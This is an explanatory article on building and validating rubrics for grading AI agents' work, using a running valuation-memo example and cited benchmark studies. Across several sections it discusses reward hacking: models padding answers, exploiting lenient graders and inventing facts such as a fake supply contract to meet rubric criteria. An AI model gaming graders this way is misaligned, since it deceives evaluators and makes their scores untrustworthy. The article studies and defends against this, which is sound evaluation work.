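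The cycle ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision. In one example, a rubric checks only that the answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the location. An attacker working on the valuation memo might give a value of $450 million and include everything the rubric asks for, but invent a supply contract to justify the sales forecast. The author could then add a criterion requiring every contract in the memo to appear in the company's files.

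Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of responses in which one was known to be better. Rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question scored the better response higher 70.1% of the time, counting ties as half. Repaired rubrics did so 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method. On one group of tests, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.4 to 4.7, so the improvement came mostly from better criteria.

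Accuracy depended on the attacker writing out a deliberately bad response. It was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects, little better than with no repair, and 72.8% when the attacker wrote a response that met the rubric but was not deliberately bad. A concrete example lets the system check that the defect exists and that the new criterion catches it.

Models trained with the repaired rubrics also did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. They led on every measure that adjusted for length or style, which suggests that they weren't winning just by writing more. Yang, Zhang and colleagues call this indirect evidence that the method reduces reward hacking. AI models confirmed all the defects, so a defect that the judge can't recognise would remain. AI models also wrote all the original rubrics, so the experiments don't show how much the method would improve a rubric written by a banker.

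### When nobody trains on the rubric

Most of this evidence comes from small models that wrote single answers and were trained on the rubrics for hundreds of steps. An evaluator who grades an agent's memos once, with a hidden rubric, isn't training the agent to score well on it. Rubric Dropout wouldn't help in that case, because ignoring random criteria would only make the scores noisier. An attack-and-repair cycle is still useful, because it takes place before the rubric is frozen.

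The faults exist even without training. The weak grader wrongly passed about 10% of medical criteria and 20% of science criteria on the original model's answers. Such errors would do little harm to a ranking if they were equally common for every agent, but an agent that mentions more topics gives a lenient grader more chances to find a match. The edits in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also changed scores without any training, so an agent that happens to name many items would gain from the same weakness.

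Mahmoud and colleagues evaluated models on HealthBench, whose rubrics played no part in the models' training. On questions where both methods gave a majority verdict, judges using the physicians' rubrics preferred the trained model 68% of the time, and judges without them preferred it 43% of the time. The habits that a model had learned from one set of rubrics therefore earned it credit on another. Companies that build AI agents also train on rubrics, so an agent may have such habits even if it was never trained on the rubric used to evaluate it.

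Showing a model the rubric can raise its scores far more than training does. When Mahmoud and colleagues put the criteria in the original model's instructions, its score from the panel rose from 0.25 to 0.75 in medicine and from 0.30 to 0.65 in science. No trained model came close to these scores without seeing the criteria. The answers may well have improved too, since a list of what to cover is helpful. But a high score from an agent that has seen the list doesn't show that it would have known what to include without it.

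Expert rubrics can still agree well with overall judgment. In *BankerToolBench*, the bankers' preferences usually matched the rubric scores, though less often when two models were close. The weaker agreement in close comparisons is a concern because, when two memos are nearly equal in substance, a few points for headings and source notes can decide which one scores higher.

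## When correct work differs from what people did before

A good memo can also lose points because it differs from the work the rubric's author had in mind. Experts learn their standards from earlier work, so every rubric they write reflects some past practice.

Past practice enters a rubric most directly through a reference deliverable. A banker who has just spent five hours valuing the manufacturer one way will tend to write criteria that describe that way. In *WorkWorlds*, the benchmark set in a reconstructed pharmaceutical company, past practice came from records of real events. Hua and Lian drafted the criteria with reference to how each event turned out, and experts revised any that didn't reflect how someone in that job would do the work. An event's outcome can be a misleading standard because it also depends on circumstances. If a firm once paid $450 million for the manufacturer,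 the price may reflect a rival bidder or a seller in a hurry.

A profession's conventions can also influence the grader without appearing in any criterion. Lau and colleagues give the model grader for *BankerToolBench* a document that lists the frameworks and standards bankers traditionally learn. Given a criterion such as "The memo uses an appropriate valuation method", the grader would then tend to interpret "appropriate" as meaning a method on that list.

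### Three departures from one reference memo

Suppose the banker who wrote the reference memo valued the manufacturer using peer multiples, which are the ratios of similar companies' values to their annual earnings. The peers are worth 7 to 8 times their earnings and the manufacturer earned $60 million last year, so the banker accepts any estimate from $420 million to $480 million. The rubric gives 10 points for an estimate in that range, 5 for a recommendation that follows from the valuation, 5 for naming at least five comparable companies, 3 for showing where the multiple comes from and 1 for formatting.

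An agent instead forecasts the cash the manufacturer will generate and discounts it at 9% a year. It expects $31.5 million next year and growth of 2% a year after that, and it justifies each figure. The value is 31.5 / (0.09 − 0.02), or $450 million. This method is as good as the banker's and gives the same value, but the memo gets 16 of the 24 points because it includes no peers and no multiple.

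A second agent uses the same model but also finds a letter in the company's files in which the largest customer gives notice that it will leave in two years. The agent estimates that the loss will cut cash flow by 15% from the third year on. The first two years' cash is worth $56 million today and the rest is worth 0.85 × $394 million, for a total of $391 million. The agent's memo, which earns 6 points, is better than the reference because the banker missed the letter and applied the multiple to last year's earnings.

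A third agent argues that demand for heat pumps will transform the manufacturer's sales over the next decade, and arrives at $560 million. Its sources are real and its arithmetic is right, but nobody can yet check the forecast, and two good bankers might well disagree about it.

| Memo | Estimate | Score | What could settle whether the estimate is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash-flow model with the banker's outlook | $450 million | 67% | a second banker checking the inputs |
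| Cash-flow model that allows for the lost customer | $391 million | 25% | the letter in the company's files |
| Cash-flow model that assumes a heat-pump boom | $560 million | 25% | nothing available today |
| Cash-flow model that forgets to deduct tax | $640 million | 25% | recalculating the cash flows |

The last row is an ordinary mistake. The rubric gives it the same score as the memo that improves on the banker's work, so an evaluator who sees only the scores can't tell them apart.

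### Evidence that graders reject valid work

While developing *Rubricon*, their method for generating rubrics, Tkachenko and colleagues tried adding criteria based on an expert's correct answer. One AI model compared a response with the expert's and listed the response's flaws, and another wrote criteria for any flaws the rubric didn't cover. The new criteria tended to require the expert's particular details and choices, so they risked penalising other valid answers. The researchers give no count of such criteria, but the same problem would arise if someone turned each difference between the $391 million memo and the banker's into a criterion.

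An expert's answer may not be very good by experts' own standards. Tkachenko and colleagues found that the human-written responses in HealthBench, the set of medical conversations, don't score highly on its physician-written rubrics, so they used the responses as examples and not as ideal answers.

In *Bridging Qualitative Rubrics and AI*, Chen, Chow and colleagues (2025) rewrote the rubrics for 15 electrical engineering questions from a university course as 71 yes-or-no checks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet applied them to ten students' answers to each question, and 92.5% of its verdicts matched those that two instructors had agreed on. Of the model's mistakes, 13.2% involved valid methods that the researchers had not anticipated, because they had based the checks on the solution taught in lectures.

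Unanticipated methods account for about seven of the roughly 53 mistakes, or 1% of the 710 verdicts (71 checks, each applied to ten students). The figure is low partly because most students presumably solve a weekly exercise the way the lecturer did. For the few who don't, the risk of a wrong verdict could be much higher. About four more mistakes involved correct answers in an unexpected form. In one, the model marked a student's value wrong after writing that it was equivalent to the expected one.

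Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) tested whether giving the grader a model solution helps, in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*. They had five AI models mark 1,151 answers to school and textbook physics questions, with and without the official solutions. GPT-3.5 had written the answers, and three people had marked them.

| | Without the solution | With the solution |
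|---|---|---|
| All five models give full marks, people gave zero | 13 answers | 2 answers |
| All five models give zero, people gave full marks | 9 answers | 12 answers |
| Average error of the models' combined mark | 12.7% of the marks | 8.3% of the marks |

The solutions made marking more accurate overall, mainly by helping the models catch wrong answers that looked right, but they didn't help the models recognise correct answers that differed from the solution. One question asked how much longer a 100-metre soccer field is than a 100-yard football field. The solution was 9.4 yards, and the models rejected 9.361. They also rejected a reasonable estimate of how many books a library could hold. The graders had instructions to credit any alternative method that was clearly correct.

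The rise from 9 to 12 is small, and the solutions may not be the only cause, because the prompt that supplied them also told the models to be strict. A further experiment gives stronger evidence that graders defer to a reference. Yeadon and colleagues made the solutions wrong, for example by a factor of ten or a reversed sign, and the average error rose to 31.6%. On five questions worth several marks, all five models gave zero to an answer that people had marked as fully correct. A grader given the banker's memo is in a similar position when it reads the memo that allows for the lost customer.

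*Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviewers checked 3,851 AI-graded answers from a calculus course at the University of California, Irvine, and judged 10.7% of the evaluations incorrect. Apart from misread handwriting, there were two main kinds of error, and both favoured work that resembled the expected solution. The grader took too many points off valid methods that the rubric didn't list, and it was too lenient with explanations that followed the familiar steps but reasoned wrongly.

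### When the convention is right

Many conventions exist because someone needs them. Bankers, for example, insist on live formulas, and Lau and colleagues found that most key values in Claude Opus 4.6's financial models were not live formulas. Legal conventions are even stricter. If a regulator or a lender requires a valuation based on peer multiples, the $450 million memo is unusable, however sound its reasoning.

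Requests for work often leave out professional requirements because everyone in the field knows them. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) derived the criteria for *FinProBench*, a benchmark of financial work, from 1,723 documents by practitioners in China's financial industry. They note that brokers' research reports always include a section on risks, whether or not the request mentions one. For 27 specialised roles, many with statutory or in-house formats, criteria drawn from real documents covered 99.1% of the professional standards in a separate set of documents, compared with 78.0% for criteria that a model wrote from the request alone. For 30 roles that were more conventional, the figures were 90.7% and 89.2%.

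These figures show that real documents are a good source of conventions that a model wouldn't predict. Because the researchers took the test's standards from documents of the same type, the figures don't show that every convention is worth enforcing.

A rubric author can ask what would go wrong for the reader if the work were done differently. Without live formulas, the manager can't change the assumptions or trace where a figure came from. *BankerToolBench* has a criterion that requires a blue colour palette, which one agent failed by using Netflix red. Whether that matters to the reader depends on whether the bank insists on its house style. If the banker valuing the manufacturer can't say what a reader loses when a memo names no peers, the criterion requiring them probably just describes how the banker worked.

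Unusual work is also often wrong. The *BankerToolBench* agent that added cost savings to revenue departed from standard practice because it misunderstood the deal. Suppose 100 memos depart from the reference and 10 of them are sound. Suppose also that a grader told to accept sound departures passes 80% of the sound memos and 20% of the unsound ones. It would pass 8 sound memos and 18 unsound ones, so an evaluator might reasonably prefer to reject every departure.

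Now suppose a stronger agent writes the 100 departures and 60 are sound. The same grader passes 48 good memos and 8 bad ones. Rejecting every departure would reject 60 good memos to keep out 40 bad ones. An unchanged strict rubric that suited weak agents can therefore become a poor one as agents improve.

### Grading results instead of methods

The banker could delete the two criteria about peers and keep the other 16 points. The $450 million memo would then score 100%. The $391 million memo would still earn only 6 of the 16 points, or 38%, because the accepted range came from the banker's method.

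Widening the range to start at $380 million would fix that, but it would also pass memos that reach the right value for bad reasons. An agent that never saw the letter and discounted the cash flows at 10% without explanation would get 31.5 / (0.10 − 0.02), or $394 million, and pass. A better criterion would be "The estimate allows for the loss of the largest customer". Any sound valuation has to account for that loss, but the method can vary. A banker using multiples could lower the earnings instead.

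Graders can also give too much credit for a final answer that looks right when the reasoning has serious errors. *Large-scale AI grading of handwritten physics assessments* (Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 sometimes did this when it graded 520 exam scripts, most of them from the selection of India's team for the International Physics Olympiad.

*WorkWorlds* grades the content of the deliverable and doesn't require the agent to follow a particular route. Each criterion comes with one or more sets of evidence that would support it. By a rough calculation from the published figures, agents with access to all the employee's files met about a quarter of the criteria for which they had read none of these sets. Hua and Lian note that other correct paths may exist. Some of these passes may instead be lucky guesses or grading mistakes, and a criterion that checks only content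 can't distinguish those from correct work done another way.

Tests meant to check only results can still require a particular method. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems, and each solution is graded by running tests from the original programmers' fix. In early 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and found that at least 59% had flawed tests that could reject working code. About 36% of the 138 had tests that required details of the original fix, such as a function name missing from the problem description. Another 19% tested for features missing from the description. The rate across the whole set is probably lower, because OpenAI audited only problems that the model often failed, but the flawed problems it found make up 16% of the set.

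The programmers' fix has the same role here as the banker's memo. An agent whose fix works but differs from theirs fails because the test's author had seen only one solution.

### Listing the alternatives

A rubric can also describe several acceptable approaches. The exam rubrics that Pathak and colleagues used list alternative valid solutions, common errors, rules for partial credit, and rules for grading later steps that follow correctly from an earlier mistake. The AI's total scores correlated with the official ones at 0.91 to 0.97, and the researchers attribute much of this agreement to the detail in the rubrics.

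For the valuation memo, the banker could accept either a sourced multiple with at least five peers or a sourced discount rate with a cash-flow forecast. The $450 million memo would then earn full marks. The rubric has to score each method as a whole. If it gives points for individual items, a memo that names a few peers and mentions a discount rate can earn points under both methods without completing a valuation by either.

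Lists help only with the routes that their writers think of, and making the items more specific can leave less room for other routes. On one quantum computing question, the original rubric asked for a correct diagram and a detailed mathematical description, and left partial credit to the grader. The AI gave one student 2 points out of 3 for a plausible sketch that the examiners thought worth 0.5. Pathak and colleagues replaced the rubric with five explicit items, such as particular labels on the axes of a rotation diagram. Exact agreement with the examiners rose from 15% to 45% of the 40 answers. The added detail stops a grader from accepting vague work, but a student who explained the same algorithm correctly in another form could now miss most of the items.

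### Rubrics made without the reference deliverable

*FinProBench* separates the standards for a job from the answer to a particular task. Its task rubrics use the human professional's deliverable for that task, and Wang, Zhou and colleagues call a human win under such a rubric "close to tautological". For the main comparison between humans and agents, they therefore used a role-level rubric, which they drew from other documents of the same type:

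1. Collect at least 20 documents by practitioners in the role, from at least three institutions.
2. Have an AI model list the structure, analysis and conventions in each document.
3. Keep the features that appear in at least 60% of them.
4. Turn those features into weighted criteria, and check that different graders apply them consistently.

Across 20 tasks, the human deliverables averaged 73.7 points out of 100, and three AI agents averaged between 69.6 and 70.3. The confidence intervals overlap, so the order could be due to chance. The humans led on structure, data accuracy, compliance and presentation, while an agent called Qoder led on depth of analysis and disclosure of risks.

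This method removes one banker's quirks but keeps habits common across the profession. Suppose that of 20 valuation memos, 14 use peer multiples and 8 use cash-flow models, with some using both. Multiples pass the 60% threshold and become a criterion, while cash-flow models, at 40%, are left out. The $450 million memo would again lose points, this time for differing from most bankers rather than from one. A valuation method introduced last year would almost certainly miss the threshold.

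A role-level rubric also misses errors that a task rubric would catch. It has to work for every valuation, so it can't contain the accepted range for this manufacturer or mention the customer's letter. The $640 million memo could score well by including every section bankers expect.

### Taking the higher of two scores

Yu and colleagues graded most calculus questions with two rubrics: a fixed one that awards set points for each step of a standard solution, and a flexible one that credits coherent reasoning, including uncommon methods. An AI model applied each rubric in a separate call, and the student received the higher score.

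In one example, students had to add up an infinite series whose sum is 4/243. One student found the right first term and ratio and wrote the sum as (4/729) / (1 − 2/3), which is correct but not simplified. Some of the student's notation was confusing. The answer got 3 points out of 3 under the flexible rubric, the same score the teaching assistant gave. It got 2 under the fixed rubric, because the grader found the notation unclear and the last step lacking in detail.

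On four quizzes with harder problems, taking the higher of the two rubrics' scores came closer to the teaching assistants' marks than using either rubric alone. Some of this improvement may have come simply from raising marks, rather than from recognizing unusual methods. Across all the quizzes Yu and colleagues compared, the AI's marks averaged 0.4 points below the teaching assistants', so a rule that can only raise marks would tend to narrow the gap whichever students it helped. They did not compare this rule with others, such as taking the average.

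The rule also inflates scores by chance. If each rubric is right on average but has independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5 points, the higher of the two scores will be too high by an average of 5/√π, or about 3 points. If an unsound memo has an independent 10% chance of passing under each rubric, it has a 19% chance of passing under at least one.

For the manufacturer, a flexible rubric might reward a memo for justifying its method and reaching an estimate that follows from its inputs. The $450 million and $391 million memos would score well, but so would the $560 million memo, because its reasoning is coherent, and perhaps the $640 million memo if the grader overlooked the missing tax. An evaluator can reduce this risk by letting the flexible rubric override only the criteria about method and keeping the checks on facts and arithmetic under both rubrics.

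### Letting an expert decide

The remaining option is to send disputed work to a person. Examiners in the Olympiad study treat their rubrics as guidelines and can credit an answer that fits none of the listed solutions. A second examiner checks each mark. Candidates in one of the exams can then ask for a regrade, and those in the others can inspect their scripts and discuss the marks with the examiners. In the engineering course, the yes-or-no checks didn't apply to unexpected methods, so the instructors had to assess those by hand.

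Appeals mostly fix marks that are too low, and they favour developers with enough staff to read the failures. A fairer rule would have an expert review every memo whose estimate falls outside the range but whose arithmetic checks out, regardless of who built the agent, plus a random sample of memos that passed.

An AI grader's reported confidence only partly shows which marks need review. In the Olympiad's final selection camp, GPT-5.5 reported confidence in 1,724 of 1,898 marks and did not flag them for review, but 87 of them (5%) differed from the official mark by more than one point.

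The expert can be wrong too. The banker who missed the customer's letter may defend the original range, and another banker with the same training may find a cash-flow model unconvincing because colleagues always use multiples. The reviewer should therefore be someone who didn't write the reference. If the reviewer accepts a departure from it, the evaluator can treat the change like any other correction to a frozen rubric.

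No appeal can settle the value in the $560 million memo, because the expert would only replace one forecast with another. A later sale would also be weak evidence, since a single price depends on who was bidding. An evaluator can still check the memo's sources and arithmetic, and whether it shows the manager how much of the estimate depends on heat pumps. The 10 points for the range could then count as undecided, neither earned nor lost. But an agent could then avoid the most important criterion by making forecasts that nobody can check, so the number of undecided verdicts should appear beside each agent's score.

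## How to test a rubric before trusting its scores

An evaluator can catch many of these faults before grading any agent. The easiest tests need only the request and the rubric. Others need a few work products of known quality, and the most laborious need experts to rate work without the rubric.

### Nine ways a rubric can fail

Aich and colleagues built their Rubric Failure Taxonomy from three experts' open-ended critiques of real rubrics. An AI model grouped the critiques into types of failure, and the experts revised the types. They then applied the list to further batches, 85 rubrics in all, until they found no new types. The memo examples in the table are illustrative.

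| Failure | What is wrong | Example for the valuation memo |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | nothing defines an evaluative word | "The memo is clear and professional" |
| Ungrounded verification | the grader must check a fact but has no answer, source or procedure | "The peers' earnings are correct", with no figures supplied |
| Non-atomic | one criterion bundles several requirements | "States the discount rate and its source" |
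| Missing criteria | no criterion covers something the request requires | the manager asks for a maximum bid, and no criterion checks for one |
| Rigid | the criterion is narrower than the request | "The sensitivity table has exactly five rows" |
| Redundant criteria | several criteria score the same thing | one criterion for a sensitivity table, another for "a table of values under other assumptions" |
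| Hackability | poor work can reach a top score by inflating a surface feature | "Lists at least ten risks" |
| Misaligned | the criterion grades something the request didn't ask for, or rests on a false assumption | "Proposes a plan to refinance the manufacturer's debt" |
| Miscalibrated weighting | minor criteria can make up for failing the main one | 10 points for formatting and 1 for the value |

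Subjective language, ungrounded verification and non-atomic criteria mainly make grading less reliable. The remaining six make the score less valid.

People who know the job can look for most of these by hand. For *JoyFrontBench* (2026), a set of web-page tasks with 2,596 criteria, two reviewers with front-end experience independently checked every criterion. They confirmed that each requirement followed from the task, that no criterion combined separate requirements, and that each check would produce evidence a grader could observe. To find missing criteria, a reviewer has to start from the request, list what it requires, and look for a criterion that covers each item.

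### Asking a panel what is essential

In 1975 the psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed a simple way to test whether an item belongs in a test. Each member of a panel says whether the item is essential, and the content validity ratio summarises the votes:

CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

Here N is the size of the panel and n is the number of members who call the item essential. The ratio is 1 if everyone does, 0 if exactly half do, and −1 if nobody does. With a panel of five, four votes give (4 − 2.5) / 2.5 = 0.6. Suppose five bankers vote on the memo's rubric:

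| Criterion | Weight | "Essential" votes | CVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value within the supported range | 10 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Recommendation follows from the valuation | 5 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Discount rate stated and sourced | 5 | 4 | 0.6 |
| Sensitivity table included | 3 | 2 | −0.2 |
| House formatting followed | 1 | 0 | −1.0 |

The average is 0.28. The author doesn't have to delete the two criteria with negative ratios, since their small weights already make them optional. Five votes are also weak evidence. If the bankers voted by flipping coins, a criterion would get at least four votes 19% of the time and all five about 3% of the time.

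### Damaging rubrics on purpose

Aich and colleagues used a simulated panel instead of real experts. GPT-5.5 read each task's instructions and wrote five one-line profiles of relevant experts. For a review of ambulance crews' cardiac care, the profiles included a medical director, a cardiologist and a documentation auditor. GPT-5.5 then judged each criterion from all five points of view.

The researchers combined these votes with other information, such as the number of criteria and how closely they fit the task's objectives, to get 17 measures of each rubric. To test whether the measures could reveal a fault, they made 720 damaged versions of 60 expert-written rubrics, half from *GDPval* and half from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Each version had one of eight failure types, all of those in the table except miscalibrated weighting, which they tested separately. The damage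 affected half the criteria in 480 versions and either a quarter or three quarters in the other 240.

A simple statistical classifier correctly identified the type of damage from the changes in the 17 measures for 75.0% of the 480 half-damaged versions, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Claude Opus 4.8, which read the task and rubric and named the fault directly, was right 56.7% of the time.

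This comparison favours the classifier, which worked from the difference between each damaged rubric and its undamaged original. Claude Opus 4.8 didn't have the originals. It also had to recognise 60 undamaged rubrics mixed in with the damaged ones, and did so only 18% of the time. On the damaged rubrics alone, its accuracy works out at about 61%. A banker with a newly written rubric has no original to compare it with either, so the 75% figure doesn't show how well the method would diagnose that rubric. Aich and colleagues acknowledge that diagnosing a rubric without an original would require norms from a large collection of rubrics.

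A model can be unreliable at reviewing rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 called about 180 rubrics misaligned when only 60 were, and it identified none of the 60 rubrics with ungrounded verification. Some of the faults it reported in undamaged rubrics may have been real, since rubrics written by experts also have faults.

The content validity ratio responded strongly to some kinds of damage. When half the criteria were made hackable, the average ratio fell by about 0.7. If the other half kept their votes, each damaged criterion lost three or four of its five votes. Rigid and misaligned criteria also lowered the average considerably. But deleting criteria had little effect, because the remaining ones still looked essential. A panel that votes only on existing criteria won't discover that the memo's rubric omits the pension liabilities.

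### Weights that run backwards

Panel votes can also help test a rubric's weights, since essential criteria should usually carry more points. Aich and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between weights and content validity ratios for 48 of the 60 rubrics. They couldn't calculate it for the other 12 because every criterion in those rubrics had the same ratio. The average correlation was weakly positive, at 0.195. It was negative in 10 rubrics, where the experts tended to give more weight to criteria the panel judged less essential.

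They also calculated the highest score a piece of work could get on each rubric after failing one criterion that most of the panel called essential. These scores averaged 95%. For the manufacturer memo, the lowest-weighted essential criteria are worth 5 of the 24 points each, so a memo could fail one and still score 79%.

The paper's abstract describes the judges as "an expert panel", but all the votes came from GPT-5.5. The result therefore shows that experts' weights ran against one model's judgments in 10 rubrics, not that the experts were wrong. They may have given heavy weight to something that looks trivial to an outsider, such as live formulas, and the *FinProBench* results suggest that a model working from the request alone misses many such conventions. The votes from the five profiles also aren't independent, because they all reflect the same gaps in the model's knowledge.

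Aich and colleagues repeated part of the damage experiment with three other models and found similar drops in the ratio for hackable, rigid and misaligned criteria. They did not report repeating the comparison with the experts' weights. A small negative correlation can also arise by chance when a rubric has only a few criteria. The 10 rubrics are good candidates for human experts to check whether the weights need changing.

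### Grading work of known quality

Reading a rubric can't show how a grader will apply it. Steunebrink (2026), in *How to Create a Benchmark*, recommends control submissions as a form of quality assurance, along with a pilot that uses human judges. A control submission is a piece of work made to test the grading, so the evaluator knows roughly what result it should get. Four kinds are useful for a rubric:

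| Control | Expected result | What a different result reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Reference deliverable | full marks, or close to it | a contradictory or mistaken criterion, a grading error, or a gap in the expert's own work |
| Degraded copy with one planted fault | only the relevant criteria fail | a missing criterion, too small a weight, or a grader that overlooks the fault |
| Empty or padded submission | nothing for the empty one, and no extra credit for padding | points for doing nothing, or a grader that accepts loosely related text |
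| Correct but unusual work | the same score as equally good conventional work | a criterion that requires the author's method |

The easiest first test is to grade the reference deliverable with the rubric. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), an AI agent writes benchmark tasks and their solutions, and the system accepts a submission only if the real grader gives its solutions at least 0.9 out of 1. This confirms that an agent can solve the task with the files provided and that the grader gives the intended answer a high score. The test would also have caught the contradictory criteria about QVC's debt. But as with the gold outputs in *APEX-Agents*, a high score shows only that the rubric is consistent with the reference.

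Degraded copies test whether the rubric penalizes the faults that matter. In *AGIBenchmark*, each faulty control has to fail on exactly the point it targets. This requirement catches graders that miss the fault or mark down unrelated parts of the work because of it. For the memo, the banker could make one copy of the reference that leaves out the tax deduction, which raises the value to $640 million, and another that keeps the right value but includes an invented supply contract. The five-criterion rubric would give the copy with the tax error 58% and the copy with the invented contract 100%.

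If a faulty copy scores too high, the verdicts on each criterion show whether the grader wrongly passed one or the rubric has no criterion for the fault.

A few successful tests don't guarantee that the grader will catch every fault. In *Agent Skills Under Change* (2026), a benchmark of agents' stored instructions, the scorer caught all 48 planted errors of one kind and passed all 48 matching error-free controls. A scorer that misses about 6% of such errors could still catch all 48 in a test of independent cases.

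Results for one grader may also not apply to the next. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how often AI models detect errors in policy evaluation papers. Early reasoning models found about 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July one model found 99% in cases with a single error. A newer grader may therefore pass on a degraded copy where last year's grader failed, so the evaluator has to rerun the controls when the grader changes.

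An empty submission should score zero, but a rubric that awards points for avoiding faults can give a blank page 29%. Lau and colleagues confirm that an agent that does nothing gets 0 in *BankerToolBench*, because it hands over no files. A harder test is to submit the firm's memo template filled with guesses. Suppose the memo contains no analysis but gives a value of $700 million, a matching recommendation, a discount rate with a plausible but invented source, and a table of made-up figures. A grader that doesn't check the source would give it 14 of the 24 points, or 58%.

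Padding works best as a test when the original memo has a known gap. For example, the evaluator could remove the source for the discount rate and add five pages of general discussion about discount rates. If the grader then passes the memo on the criterion for citing a source, it is rewarding discussion of the topic instead of the source.

Training a model on the rubric is a stronger test of whether its points are easy to exploit. Lau and colleagues trained two small models on 80 of their tasks and tested them on the other 20. With the best training method for each, the smaller model's score rose from 1% to 13% and the larger one's from 3% to 14%. The models used tools more often, and the researchers found no evidence of reward hacking. But models that score this low can still improve in many legitimate ways, so the result doesn't rule out that a stronger model would exploit the rubric.

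Correct but unusual work is harder to obtain, because the rubric's author may not think of the alternatives. In *Beyond Task Success* (2026), a benchmark of how efficiently agents use tools, the checker must accept equivalent valid submissions and reject ones with targeted errors. The researchers also collect three independent solutions per task to find valid results missing from the reference. *FrontierVideo* (2026), a benchmark of video production, also uses valid alternatives and targeted faults, along with null or frozen controls.

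To test the memo rubric, a second banker could value the manufacturer without seeing the reference. If this banker uses peer multiples and also reaches $450 million, the five-criterion rubric gives the second memo 19 of 24 points, or 79%, because that memo has no discount rate.

Evaluators can also test whether a rubric correctly ranks models whose relative strength they already know. Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Factory*, applied such checks to coding benchmarks built from their company's own code. A deliberately trivial benchmark failed the checks, as did five broken graders. When the researchers shuffled the models' labels so that there was no true order, a benchmark passed in at most 1.4% of simulations. They describe the checks as necessary but not sufficient. For instance, a rubric that rewards length could rank the models correctly only because the stronger ones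 write more.

### Comparing scores with bankers' judgment

The people who made the rubric also choose the control submissions, so the controls may miss whatever the rubric misses. Experts who judge work without seeing the rubric can reveal such gaps. In the medical experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, AI judges working without the rubric found that higher-scoring answers were often worse overall.

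*BankerToolBench* based its pass mark of 80 on a comparison of this kind. Bankers rated how close each deliverable was to ready, said whether they would start from scratch or work from the AI's output, and estimated the chance of a bad outcome, such as a lost deal, if they submitted it unchanged.

To find the mark, Lau and colleagues calculated this ratio for each possible value T, counting work as acceptable if it needed at most light edits:

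relative risk = P(acceptable | score ≥ T) / P(acceptable | score < T)

The ratio was highest at a mark of 80, where it was 3.35, close to the 3.68 between two bankers.

The bankers rated none of the work "sendable as-is", so their ratings don't show what score, if any, would mean that work could go out unedited. Bankers had also completed every task themselves, and Lau and colleagues might have filled this gap by mixing in some of those deliverables, unlabeled. That would have shown whether work that bankers consider ready to send also scores highest.

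In the separate blind comparison of AI deliverables, bankers judged formatting, accuracy and overall quality. The table shows how often they preferred the model with the higher rubric score, excluding ties.

| Question | GPT-5.4 and Grok 4 (48 comparisons) | GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 (30 comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 100.0% | 51.7% |
| Accuracy | 97.7% | 82.6% |
| Overall quality | 97.8% | 75.9% |

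The comparison with Claude Opus 4.6 is the harder test. On formatting, the scores predicted the bankers' choices no better than chance. Lau and colleagues say this follows from the design, because senior bankers wanted technical correctness weighted much more heavily than presentation.

The 75.9% must be 22 of 29 clear choices, a sample so small that the 95% interval runs from roughly 58% to 88%. It is also unclear whether "higher overall score" refers to the two deliverables being compared or to the models' averages across all tasks. If it means the averages, GPT-5.4 is always the higher scorer, and the figures measure only how often bankers preferred it. They would then support the ranking of the models but not the scores on individual tasks.

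A rubric can disagree with experts and still be right, since many of these bankers had forgotten to check for live formulas. Someone therefore has to read the cases where scores and ratings differ and decide which to believe.

### Testing the memo's rubric in order

It makes sense to run the cheap tests first, because each correction to the rubric can change the results of later ones.

1. List what the manager's request requires, and match the list to the criteria in both directions. Suppose the manager asked about risks to the price. No criterion covers them, so the author adds one worth 5 points about the pension liabilities.
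2. Ask five bankers who didn't write the rubric to vote on each criterion before they see the weights. If a heavily weighted criterion gets few votes, its author should explain what a reader would lose without it.
3. Have the intended grader mark the control memos several times each, and look at every verdict that differs from the expected one.
4. Revise the rubric and run all the controls again. In this example, the author accepts a sourced multiple in place of a sourced discount rate, and caps the score at 50% if the value is wrong or the memo invents a contract.

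The table shows the effect of these changes, assuming that the reference memo and its copies explain the pension liabilities, as the memo based on peer multiples does.

| Control memo | Original rubric | Revised rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Banker's reference | 100% | 100% |
| Copy that forgets to deduct tax | 58% | 50% |
| Copy with an invented contract | 100% | 50% |
| Template filled with guesses | 58% | 48% |
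| Blank page | 0% | 0% |
| Sound valuation from peer multiples | 79% | 100% |

Rerunning the controls matters because a repair can create a new fault. If the author had given 10 points for inventing no contracts instead of using a cap, the blank page would have scored 10 out of 39, or 26%.

5. Collect new memos from AI models that won't be in the final comparison, and mix in some by human professionals. Have at least two bankers rate each memo without seeing the rubric or knowing who wrote it. If the firm plans to use the rubric as a template, the memos should cover several companies.
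6. Choose a pass mark using half the companies and test it on the other half. Report how many memos above and below the mark the bankers would accept. If they accept all of ten independent memos above it, the true share of unacceptable ones could still be as high as 26%, so a firm that wants to skip human review needs many more.
7. Freeze the rubric, and store the control memos with it. Run them again whenever the grader model or its instructions change, before comparing any new scores with old ones.
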